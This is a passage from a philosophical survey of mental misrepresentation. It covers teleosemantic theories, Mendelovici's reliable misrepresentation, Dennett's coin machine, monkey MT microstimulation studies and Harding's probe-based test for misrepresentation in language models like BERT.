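Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions, but they differ over whose functions matter. Ruth Millikan's theory emphasizes the systems that use a representation. Every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and both owe their existence to selection or learning. The content is the condition that had to hold in the past for the consumer's response to help in the way that explains why such consumers still exist. In one of her examples, a beaver splashes its tail on the water and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time, and it is false if there is none.

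On this theory a state can be false most of the time. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) describes cockroaches, whose rear appendages are sensitive to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. Artiga thinks there is probably no predator on most of these occasions. Even so, the firing means something like "predator nearby", because the mechanism spread as a result of the occasions when there was one. If the firing instead meant whatever it correlated with best, that would probably be "fast-moving air", and the false alarms would all count as correct.

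Critics complain that Millikan's theory assigns strange contents. Pietroski imagines a species, the kimu, in which a mutation gives some members an enjoyable internal state caused by red things. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this consequence, but replies that a state can represent something other than its cause. A tortoise, for example, can recognise something as food even though nutritional value is invisible.

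On Karen Neander's theory of perceptual content, a perceptual state represents whatever natural selection favoured the system for responding to with that state. Selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has, so the kimu's state has the more familiar content "red", and it is false when something that isn't red sets it off. The theory also excludes nearer causes, such as the light reflected from an object. A visual system responds to that light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse, so it represents the object.

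### What the frog gets wrong

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. What does the state that triggers the snap represent? On Millikan's theory it means "frog food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it fed them. On Neander's it means "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value. Other philosophers prefer "fly". All three contents leave room for error, but they disagree about when the errors occur:

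| What sets off the snap | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right |
| A small, dark, moving pellet that is nutritious | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A small, dark, moving pellet that is not nutritious | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The frog can also be in error on Neander's theory, as the last row shows. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs. Some early discussions were therefore mistaken in assuming that the frog could be wrong only if its state meant "fly" or "frog food".

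All three contents meet the adequacy condition, so philosophers have had to choose between them on other grounds. Neander appeals to vision science, where researchers explain what an animal can see by starting from the visible features of objects. Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu by arguing that a content should make behaviour reasonable, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Daniel Dennett and, more recently, Bergman think it acceptable if nothing settles exactly what the frog represents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no existing theory solves the problem, and proposes another.

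### Errors that happen every time

All of these theories except the crude causal theory and the strict informational theory allow a state to be wrong occasionally. They have more trouble meeting Mendelovici's stronger demand that a theory also allow colour experience to be wrong every time. She compares such experiences to an aptitude test that gives a student the same score every time but doesn't measure aptitude. The test is reliable without being valid, and a mental state can likewise be reliable without being true. She later gives a definition in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016), where a representation of a property reliably misrepresents if every state that uses it to ascribe the property to something is false, and these ascriptions reliably occur together with some type of circumstance.

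Suppose that nothing is red, and that surfaces that reflect light in a certain way cause experiences of red. The experience is still useful. People can find their car in a parking lot by looking for something red, as long as the car looks red to them each time, and the experience presumably helped our ancestors in similar ways. On a teleosemantic theory, the experience therefore represents the way the surface reflects light, since that is what made it useful. The experience is then true, so the theory removes the supposed error, much as the crude causal theory did.

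Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence has the same difficulty. In a world without colours, surfaces still cause experiences of red, so their power to do so doesn't seem to depend on any power of colours. Fodor could say that a law connects colours with the experience even though no colour has ever existed. Mendelovici finds it implausible that a law with no instances would be more basic than the law we observe connecting surfaces with the experience.

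She thinks the problem is that, on all these theories, a state can be false only if something else has also gone wrong. A teleosemantic theory does allow colour experience to be false if our ancestors lived among colours that have since disappeared. But this error would be temporary, because selection would eventually give the experience a new content that matched what now makes it useful. Fodor similarly remarked in 1984 that if content depends on the functions of our cognitive mechanisms, beliefs formed in ideal circumstances have to be true.

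She gives two reasons for thinking that a theory should not rule such errors out. One is that they could explain some patterns of success and failure. We can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but we may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps we experience heaviness as a property that the book has on its own, when we are actually detecting a relation between the book and the Earth. The experience would then be reliable enough for recognising the book but misleading about the moon. The other is that the theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. We have useful experiences of red. If it followed from a theory of content that something must be or have been red, we could settle an old dispute about the world without examining the surfaces of objects.

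Artiga replied on behalf of teleosemantics. Mendelovici's original definition required only that most uses of the state be false, and the cockroach's alarm seems to satisfy that, so she changed "most or all" to "all". Artiga also describes a toad raised in a laboratory where every moving black thing it sees is a nutritious pellet. If toads represent flies, this one is wrong all its life. Teleosemantics then excludes only one kind of case, in which one property explains why selection favoured the state but the state represents a different property. Artiga denies that this is a fault, because excluding the case just restates the teleosemantic claim that a state represents whatever explains its selection.

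That defence, if it worked, would also save the crude causal theory. A crude causal theorist could equally say that a state represents whatever causes it, so excluding error just restates the theory. Mendelovici makes the general point that a consequence of a theory can be unacceptable even if it follows directly.

Artiga has a more substantial reply about colour. Artiga argues that if a property explains why we have a way of representing it, the property must have existed in the past, and that scientists reason like this all the time. For example, critics of the view that humans innately fear spiders object that only 0.1% of spider species are poisonous, so the fear would have brought little advantage. Mendelovici answers that this argument concerns what would have been useful, and that a false representation can be useful. Artiga adds that it takes scientific work to find out what an experience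 of red represents, so nobody can conclude that colours exist without doing that work. Mendelovici thinks that introspection, or the inferences people draw from their experiences, can give good evidence of what colour experience represents before anyone has studied its evolutionary history.

The dispute therefore depends on whether we have evidence about content that doesn't come from a theory of content. We surely have some, since otherwise nobody could have objected to the contents that the crude causal theory assigns. But the evidence is much weaker in the case of colour. Everyone has at some time mistaken one thing for another, whereas it is controversial whether colour experience always misleads us. A theory that rules out ordinary mistakes would conflict with something we know, while one that rules out lasting, useful error conflicts only with something that may be true, which counts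 against the theory but doesn't refute it.

### Explaining error and fixing content

The frog example suggests that a theory can explain how error is possible without settling what a state means. Millikan remarked in 2004 that functions in a theory like hers serve to explain error rather than to fix content. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* rejects this separation, arguing that making room for error is just specifying the contents of states in such a way that they can be false. In the case of the crude causal theory, for example, we can count the cow as a mistake only by giving R a content that excludes cows.

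This is right about particular errors, since nobody can say whether a frog that snaps at a nutritious pellet has made a mistake without first deciding whether its state means "fly" or "frog food". But a theory can meet the adequacy condition without giving such verdicts. Dretske explained how a magnetosome could fail to do its job without being able to say what the job was. Explaining error and determining content come close to being the same task only if explaining error means saying, for every possible situation, whether the state would be false in it, which would fix the state's correctness condition. Even that might not settle every difference in content. Ryder's discussion of such pairs implies that the thoughts that a triangle is equilateral and that it is equiangular are false in exactly the same cases, yet a student can believe one and doubt the other.

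Problems about content can also arise without error. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of a dog. The question caused the thought, so a causal theorist has to explain why the thought means "dog" rather than "dog or question about Fido". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, the person has not formed a false belief. The distality problem can also arise when nothing is misrepresented. When the observer looks at a real horse, the horse and its image on the retina are both present, so R is correct whichever of them it represents.

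A theory of content can allow for error without appealing to functions. Fodor's does so through dependence between laws, and Usher argues in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that statistical relations together with categorization performance can also allow for it. Cummins explains error as a mismatch between a representation's content and its target.

Millikan's remark seems to fit Dretske's theory better than her own. Dretske already used indication to supply the candidate contents, and he added functions because indication cannot be false. On Millikan's theory, the past successes of the frog's prey-catching system determine what its signals had to correspond to. Functions therefore help to give the signal the content "frog food", and they also explain why the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet that can't feed it.

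## Judging a state by whether it can be wrong

Suppose a neuroscientist finds some cells that fire in response to most horses and a few cows, and wants to know whether the firing represents anything. To use the misrepresentation condition as a test, the neuroscientist would have to find out whether the firing can be wrong. That requires first deciding which firings would be wrong, because nothing about a single firing marks it as a mistake.

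### The circularity argument

The argument that this test is circular goes as follows:

1. To show that a state R can misrepresent, one has to describe a situation in which R occurs and its content is false.
2. Which situations those are depends on what R's content is.
3. So without a content for R, no situation counts as an error and the test can't begin.
4. If the tester may stipulate any content, almost every state passes, because almost every state sometimes occurs when some condition or other doesn't hold.
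5. If the tester instead has good evidence for a particular content, that evidence already supports the claim that R has a content and the claim about what it is. The test then adds nothing.

The invented record of 1,000 encounters illustrates the fourth step. R occurred 520 times, 480 with a horse and 40 with a cow at night.

| Stipulated content of R | False occurrences out of 520 |
|---|---|
| Horse | 40 |
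| Cow at night | 480 |
| Cow by day | 520 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 |

R can be wrong under each of the first three stipulations, including the absurd one on which it has never been right. It can also be wrong under the last, because a haystack could still set it off. Counting errors doesn't help us choose between these contents either, since the content with the fewest errors is the disjunction that caused problems for causal theories, and nobody would choose the content with the most. States that plainly aren't thoughts pass the test just as easily. If we stipulate that a fast heartbeat means the person is excited, then it is wrong whenever the person has just climbed the stairs instead.

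Ryder finds a similar circularity in theories that say a state represents whatever it correlates with strongly enough. How often a judgement is true depends on its subject, since temperature is easier to judge than anger. A theorist could therefore set the right level of correlation for each state only by "taking a peek" at its content in advance. This is a serious fault in a psychosemantic theory, but someone who is only testing a state may use any evidence about its content that doesn't come from the test itself.

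The argument also allows one modest use of the condition, which is to rule out a particular content. The strong wording ruled out "a fire is burning" for a cell that can become active only when there is a fire. This was not circular, because we supposed the content only for the sake of argument. But the result counts only against that content. The cell might become active near a small fire, so the test does not rule out the proposal that its activity means "a large fire is burning". For any state that ever occurs, we can find some content that could be false at the time, so failing the test for one content never shows that a state has no content at all.

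### A fuel gauge and a thermostat

A fuel gauge with a stuck float points to "half" when the tank is nearly empty. Any driver would call this an error. But the needle's position also depends on the current in the gauge's wire, as Ryder notes, and the needle is showing the current correctly. If the needle represented the strength of the current, it would be right today and wrong on a day when the needle itself jammed. The needle can therefore be wrong whether it represents fuel or current, and drivers take it to represent fuel because they want to know about fuel. Hacohen (2024) cites Dretske on this dependence on users, and reports that practically all theories of representation treat a correspondence between an internal state and the world as necessary but not sufficient.

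We can explain what a gauge represents by appealing to the people who use it. Explaining thoughts this way threatens a regress, because if a thought had its content only through somebody's interpretation, the interpreter's thoughts would need an interpreter too. Philosophers call the aboutness of a state its intentionality. They distinguish derived intentionality, which a thing gets from the thoughts and purposes of its users, from original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's thoughts or purposes.

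A thermostat, unlike a gauge, acts on its own readings, which helps narrow down what its state represents. Imagine one in which a metal strip bends as it warms up and turns off the heater at 20°C. If someone leaves a lamp under the strip, the heater goes off in a cold room. Turning off the heater makes sense if the room is warm, so perhaps the strip's state means that the room is warm, and it is now wrong. But if the thermostat's job is to keep the strip itself from getting too warm, it did nothing wrong. Given what the thermostat does, it would be odd to say that the strip represents the humidity, but the strip could still represent either the room's temperature or its own. To settle which, we would again have to ask why people install thermostats.

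### Dennett's coin machine

In the 1980s Daniel Dennett made the same point with a soft-drink machine built in the United States. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, and the machine then accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q. We would naturally say that Q means "this is a US quarter" and that the machine accepts slugs by mistake. Dennett argues that the machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because of the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users.

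Suppose that someone now ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. When the machine starts earning its keep in Panama, different coins count as mistakes:

| What puts the machine into Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Right | Wrong |
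| Quarter-balboa | Wrong | Right |
| Slug | Wrong | Wrong |

Nothing inside the machine has changed. A technician who traced every circuit in either country would find that all three objects can cause Q. Q could be wrong in both countries, but the error would be different in each.

Dennett also asks about the first coin the machine accepts in Panama. Following Millikan, he judges this acceptance by why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, accepting the first one is already correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although the machine may soon acquire the new function.

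Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant, because artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the machine. He imagines someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, learn from its errors and perhaps form alliances with other robots. If all artifacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however clever it is. But Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines for their genes, and if that is right, our intentionality is derived as well. Natural selection left no document specifying what our states are for. Dennett concludes that when two accounts of a state's function are both well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct.

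He concludes that error is a problem for all and only those who believe in original intentionality. On his view, one can ask which interpretation makes the best sense of a frog's design, and some snaps will be mistakes under that interpretation. He holds that there is no deeper fact about what the frog's state means, so no test could discover one.

Realists have several answers. Dretske wrote to Dennett that an artifact couldn't have original intentionality when it was first made, but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Dennett replied that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state its meaning, selection can too. Many realists would agree. They can add that what the machine's state means depends on what its owners want, whereas the standard for a frog's state comes from its ancestry and nobody chose it.

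That seems a good reply to the claim that all content depends on interpretation, but it doesn't show that history always determines what a state means. The frog's ancestors may have met flies and food together so regularly that nothing in their history favours "fly" over "food" as the content of the frog's state. A realist can accept some of this indeterminacy and still hold that the state doesn't mean "horse".

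The misrepresentation condition is hard to use as a test for content, whether the best interpretation determines which states are errors or a history of selection or learning does. In both cases, one has to look beyond the state and its causes to find out which occurrences were wrong.

### Letting errors decide between candidates

The last step of the circularity argument relied on the other evidence identifying a single content. Often that evidence only narrows the possible contents to a few, and mistakes can then help to decide between them.

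The coin machine shows how this can work if we include the people who maintain it. Dennett remarks that if slugs became common, the owners would want better sensors, though they would accept a few slugs if the sensors cost more than the losses. If quarter-balboas became a similar problem in the United States, the owners there would try to keep them out too, whereas owners in Panama would try to keep out quarters. So someone who knew only that Q was about some kind of coin could find out which kind by watching what the owners tried to fix. What the owners left alone would prove little, since it might be an error that cost less than fixing it.

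In an animal or a person, learning and self-correction can do what the owners do for the machine. Suppose that other evidence leaves two candidates for the content of the observer's state R, "horse" and "horse or cow at night". R occurs one night in front of a cow, and then someone points a flashlight at the animal. A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed looking at what the observer expected to see. The two contents also lead to different predictions about what happens next, assuming that the observer recognises the cow and tends to give up states that turn out to be false:

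| After the light comes on | If R means "horse" | If R means "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The observer is surprised to see a cow | The observer had allowed for a cow |
| R itself | R stops | R can continue, because its content is still true |
| Plans | The observer puts the saddle away | The observer had made plans that suited either animal |
| Later nights | Cows gradually set off R less often | Cows set off R as often as before |

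Some invented numbers show how strong such evidence can be. Suppose that R would stop with a probability of 0.9 if it meant "horse", and with a probability of 0.2 if it meant "horse or cow at night", since the observer might simply lose interest. If this happens on ten separate nights and R stops on eight of them, the evidence favours "horse" by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.2)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.8)² ≈ 2,600.

That evidence strongly supports "horse", but only over the other candidate on the list. "Horse or zebra" leads to the same predictions for all ten nights, so the evidence doesn't favour "horse" over it. The experimenter would need to bring a zebra to distinguish between the two.

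The two probabilities also depend on assumptions about how the observer uses R. Perhaps R means "horse or cow at night", and the observer carelessly moves from it to a second state that means "horse", in which case the second state would be the mistaken one. Dennett says something similar about the frog. If the signal from its eye means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina, the signal is true and the error comes later, somewhere in the brain. One could investigate where the observer's error lies by checking whether experience changes R's response to cows or only the step from R to the second state. The surprise raises a further problem because it depends on what the observer's expectation meant. It is safer to rely on something the experimenter can judge without interpreting another mental state, such as whether the observer carries a saddle to a cow.

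Baker and colleagues reach a compatible result by comparing how different fields use the word "representation", and they describe three levels. At the first, a representation is any internal state that carries information. As the prism glasses showed, carrying information isn't enough to pick out errors. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the information.

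Their example for the second level is the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds strongly to faces. If it responded in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces, then going by information alone, its activity would represent "face or face-like object". But if we assume that its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet would be an error. An assumption about format can also give us errors. If later brain areas can separate two kinds of activity only with a straight boundary, the errors are the patterns that fall on the wrong side of the best such boundary.

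At the third level, researchers start with an error that somebody has actually made. When a hand closes on empty air, for example, they look for the internal state whose effects would have been appropriate if an object had been there. This ties the misrepresentation to a real failure rather than to a task the researchers have assumed. But Baker and colleagues add that knowing what a state causes may not settle its content, and they cite the continuing dispute about the frog.

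### Changing what a monkey reports

Neuroscientists can also cause mistakes deliberately. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome changed monkeys' judgements about motion by passing a weak current through the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex. More than 90% of the neurons there respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction.

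Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe this experiment and earlier work on the same task in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*. A monkey watched dots, some of which moved together while the rest appeared at random places. The weaker the common motion, the harder it was to tell its direction. After damage to a small part of MT, the monkey needed three to eight times as much common motion to tell the direction, but it could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. The researchers also recorded from 60 neurons and calculated how well one could judge the direction from a single neuron's firing. For 76% of the neurons, the weakest motion one could reliably detect from the firing was within a factor of two of the weakest the monkey could detect.

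For the stimulation experiment, the researchers put the dots in the part of the visual field that the neurons near the electrode responded to. On each trial, the common motion was in either these neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point while the dots were visible, then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. The researchers ran the current during a random half of the trials. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a later review, explains that an artificial signal should combine with a simultaneous visual one, which may produce a more natural pattern of activity than stimulation alone.

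The researchers tried this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. The effect was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved in that direction in one experiment, and another 20.1% in a different one.

Several checks suggest that the current changed the visual signal and didn't just push the eyes towards one of the lights. The directions of the eye movements varied from site to site and had no consistent relation to the direction of motion. At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current shifted the choices in opposite directions. The effect mostly or entirely disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

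This result is good evidence that the monkeys use the activity in MT to judge motion. When the dots move down and the current excites neurons that prefer upward motion, it is natural to say that the neurons misrepresent the motion. But that description depends on what the researchers already knew. They had measured which direction the neurons preferred and trained the monkeys on a task with right and wrong answers. The experiment then confirmed that the activity affected behaviour as one would expect if it meant "upward motion here".

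This evidence didn't depend on errors either. In the two experiments with these figures, the current increased choices of the preferred direction at every motion strength tested, including on trials where the dots did move in that direction and the extra choices were therefore correct. The evidence for the content was the direction in which the current shifted the monkey's choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

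A later experiment used stimulation to compare rival contents. Many neurons in MT respond to depth as well as motion, so their activity might mean "rightward motion", "something near", or "rightward motion nearby". *A causal role for V5/MT neurons coding motion-disparity conjunctions* (2013) reports stimulating such neurons in two macaques that were watching two transparent sheets of dots move in opposite directions. The sheets look like a rotating cylinder, and the way it seems to turn depends on which sheet is in front. The three contents lead to different predictions about stimulation:

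- **"Rightward motion".** The reported rotation should not change, because some dots move to the right whichever way the cylinder turns.
- **"Something near".** The reported rotation should not change either, because there is a near surface in both cases.
- **"Rightward motion nearby".** The monkey should report counterclockwise rotation more often.

The third prediction fits the result. According to *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, the current added a signal specific to the combination of motion and depth. The reply to the circularity argument requires this kind of comparison, which again didn't depend on the monkey making a mistake. If nothing in the display shows which sheet is in front, neither answer is wrong, but a change in the monkey's reports can still be evidence for one content over another.

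Other results make the shifts harder to interpret. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. The size of the effect depended on how strongly the neurons responded to depth, even though the monkeys only had to report direction. The study of reward found that rewards also change how stimulation affects monkeys' decisions. A monkey's choice therefore depends on how the rest of its brain uses the signal and on what the monkey stands to gain, so we can't infer the neurons' content from the choice alone.

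### What researchers say about misrepresentation

None of these experimenters needed the misrepresentation condition to interpret their results. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, asked more directly whether scientists think in terms of it. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, Favela and Machery analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read short descriptions of brain activity and rated their agreement with six ways of describing it, including "represents", "carries information" and "responds to", on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

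One description concerned a brain area that responds to faces and, on one occasion, to a house. On average, the neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, contrary to Favela and Machery's prediction. The philosophers were less unwilling, as Favela and Machery had expected.

The other three parts of the survey looked at what makes scientists call something a representation. A large majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists read about a particular brain response, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus, though they readily agreed that the brain "responded to" the stimulus. It made little difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area. Learning that an area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces had no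 detectable effect on their use of "represents". Psychologists were more willing to use the word if the area responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses, but there was no clear evidence of this among neuroscientists.

Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, and that scientists should reform it or perhaps give it up. Vilarroya's earlier paper, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), also started from the lack of a widely accepted view about what makes neural activity a representation, and looked for criteria for genuine neural representations in how active scientists use the term.

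In a commentary with the same title as Favela and Machery's paper, Richmond (2023) accepts their finding but not their conclusion. Scientists can use a concept without using it to sort things into kinds. Engineers model traffic with fluid mechanics, for example, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would be the wrong way to judge this work. Richmond suggests studying what scientists can predict or explain once they describe something as a representation.

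There is also a simpler explanation of the answers about the house. The participants learned what usually activated the area and that there had been one exception, but not that anyone had mistaken the house for a face or acted differently because of the response. The response could have been random noise, or the area might respond to some feature that this house shared with faces. If the circularity argument is right, the participants didn't have enough information to call the response an error, so their reluctance was reasonable.

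So the survey doesn't show that scientists reject the misrepresentation condition. Someone who believes that representations must be able to misrepresent can still refuse to say that a state misrepresents if they aren't sure it represents anything. The survey does suggest that few scientists treat an exception to a correlation as a misrepresentation without further evidence. A better survey would add that evidence step by step, for instance by telling some participants that the person greeted the house.

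### Whether a state has a content, and which

Errors can do little to establish that a state has any content. The comparison at the window assumed that R meant something. If R meant nothing and merely triggered a response, bad results could still make cows set off R less often on later nights. To establish that R has a content, one would have to show that saying R means "horse" explains more than saying that certain shapes set it off. A flexible pattern of behaviour would help to show this, for example if the observer fetches a saddle, calls the stable and closes the gate, then undoes all three when the light comes on. But the reason for thinking that R has a content is then that it guides a range of behaviour, including on nights when there really is a horse.

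Errors are more useful for deciding which content a state has, if we already have reason to think it has some and a short list of candidates. They can rule out candidates whose predictions fail, but they can't separate candidates that would be false on all the same occasions. This method also requires the system or its keepers to respond to mistakes, which they don't always do. Mendelovici thinks colour experience might mislead us every time. If it does, it is still so useful that people never have a reason to correct it, and an observer who looked only for corrections would wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

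## Testing a neural network state for misrepresentation, step by step

The experimenters who stimulated area MT could push a group of neurons one way or the other, but they couldn't set each neuron to a chosen value. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read and change any activation. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford University, used this access to turn the misrepresentation condition into an experimental procedure, which is still the fullest attempt to make it testable.

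Harding's main example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers have trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests that BERT made this mistake because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when it is a noun here. The suggestion may well be false, and she wants to know what would make it true and how one could find out.

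### Three criteria

Harding divides a network into two parts. The upstream part turns an input, such as a sentence, into an activation vector v, a list of numbers from one place in the network. The downstream part turns v into an output, such as the verdict "grammatical". The network's task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She stipulates this measure, and so leaves open where a standard of success would come from if nobody stipulated one.

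The researcher also chooses a property to investigate, such as a word's part of speech, and gives each input a true label, such as "noun" for "waltzes". The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, meaning the set of vectors that the network produces for all the inputs in the task. A single vector won't do, because a message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and a decoding scheme has to cover many messages. Harding suggests that the pattern represents the property if it meets three criteria:

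- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the vector to misrepresent the property of some input in the task.

The third criterion is meant to help explain why a network fails, just as use helps explain why it succeeds. In a 2023 preprint, Harding wrote that it is "precisely misrepresentation" that explains a failure on a particular input. The later version calls misrepresentation "one source of failure", which is more accurate, because the downstream part of the network could reach the wrong verdict even if the vector represented the part of speech correctly.

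The procedure tests these criteria in order. The order matters because of the circularity argument. The researcher supplies the content "noun", so the first two tests have to give some reason to accept that content before anyone can call a particular vector wrong.

### Finding the information

To test for Information, researchers train a probe g, which takes in the vector v and gives a probability for each label. They train the probe on some inputs and test it on others. Its loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. If "noun" is the true label, a probe that gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 2.32 bits. Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on the test inputs is below some threshold.

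A low loss guarantees that the activations carry information, because

mutual information = H(label) − H(label given v) ≥ H(label) − the probe's expected loss,

where H is the uncertainty in bits. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the part of speech.

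Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* reviews the well-known limits of probes. One is that a probe's score means little without a comparison. Probes can extract much even from a network with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise which words go with which labels, in which case its score reflects the probe more than the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed giving each word a random label and training a second probe on those labels. That probe can succeed only by memorising, so the gap between the two scores is a better guide than the first score alone. They found that linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations for each label, tended to have a large gap, while more complex probes could be accurate and still have a small one.

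A more serious limit is that the network may not use the information a probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a linguistic property did not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the activations. This is why Harding requires more than Information.

### Taking the information away

To test for Use, researchers edit the vector so that it carries less information about the property, then check whether the output gets worse. Harding measures how much information a vector carries, relative to a probe, by how certain the probe's prediction is. If an edit turns v into a(v), it meets what she calls the ablate condition when

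H(g(a(v))) > H(g(v)) for every successful and plausible probe g.

Suppose that BERT correctly classifies "The band played waltzes until midnight" as grammatical, and that the only labels are "noun" and "verb". A probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.95, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. An edit lowers the probability to 0.55, which raises the uncertainty to 0.99 bits. If BERT uses this information, the probability it assigns to the sentence being grammatical should fall, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.60.

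The condition covers every plausible probe because nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the part of speech. We can trace every calculation in it, but none is labelled as the step that checks for nouns. The probes stand in for the various ways the downstream part might do this. Harding provisionally requires a plausible probe to be linear and to do better than any smaller probe of the same kind. In practice, researchers would train several probes and treat them as a sample.

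The edit should also leave other properties alone. This is the control condition, which Harding states with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log₂ (p(z) / q(z)).

The sum is over all labels z, and the divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. An edit meets the control condition for another property Y if D(g(v) ‖ g(a(v))) is approximately zero for every successful and plausible probe g for Y.

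Finally, the output must get worse "in an expected way". One of Harding's referees gave the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes both probabilities to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, that isn't evidence, because the model still favors the singular verb.

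### Correcting "waltzes"

For the third criterion, researchers look at inputs on which the network failed. They edit the vector so that the probes move closer to the true label, and check whether the output improves. If t is the true label distribution, the edit must satisfy

D(t ‖ g(a(v))) < D(t ‖ g(v)) for every successful and plausible probe g,

and it must again meet the control condition for other properties. Harding calls such an edit a correct intervention. The vector misrepresents the property if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

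"Waltzes" is definitely a noun in the sentence about John, so t gives "noun" a probability of 1, and the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". Suppose the edit raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The divergence then falls from −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits to −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. A second plausible probe might go from 0.3 to 0.8, reducing its divergence from 1.74 to 0.32 bits. If another plausible probe had moved away from "noun", the edit would not have counted as a correction.

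The other invented numbers in this table come from a control probe, from the verdict, and from an edit of the same size in a random direction:

| | Before | After the correction | After a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "noun" for "waltzes" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Divergence from the true label | 2.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 2.18 bits |
| Probability of "verb" for "danced" (control) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
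| Probability of "grammatical" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The correction changes the verdict from "ungrammatical" to "grammatical" and hardly affects the control probe. The probe's predictions before and after the correction diverge by only 0.002 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for the random edit. Harding recommends random edits as a baseline for how much disturbance of the controls to tolerate, since any change to the vector will disturb them a little. Random edits are also a useful baseline for the verdict, because if they too had raised the probability of "grammatical" to 0.8, the improvement would not have depended on nouns.

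The true label doesn't have to be certain. In Harding's second example, the language model GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and outputs that the patient was unwell. With "he" in place of "she", it outputs that the doctor was unwell. One explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex, so the true label could be an even split between "male" and "female". A correction would then make the probes less certain.

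Researchers can make such edits by gradient descent. They calculate which small change to the activations would reduce the probe's loss fastest, make that change, and repeat. Harding suggests adding a penalty whenever a control probe moves:

total loss = loss of the noun probe + Σ λ × (loss of each control probe relative to its original prediction),

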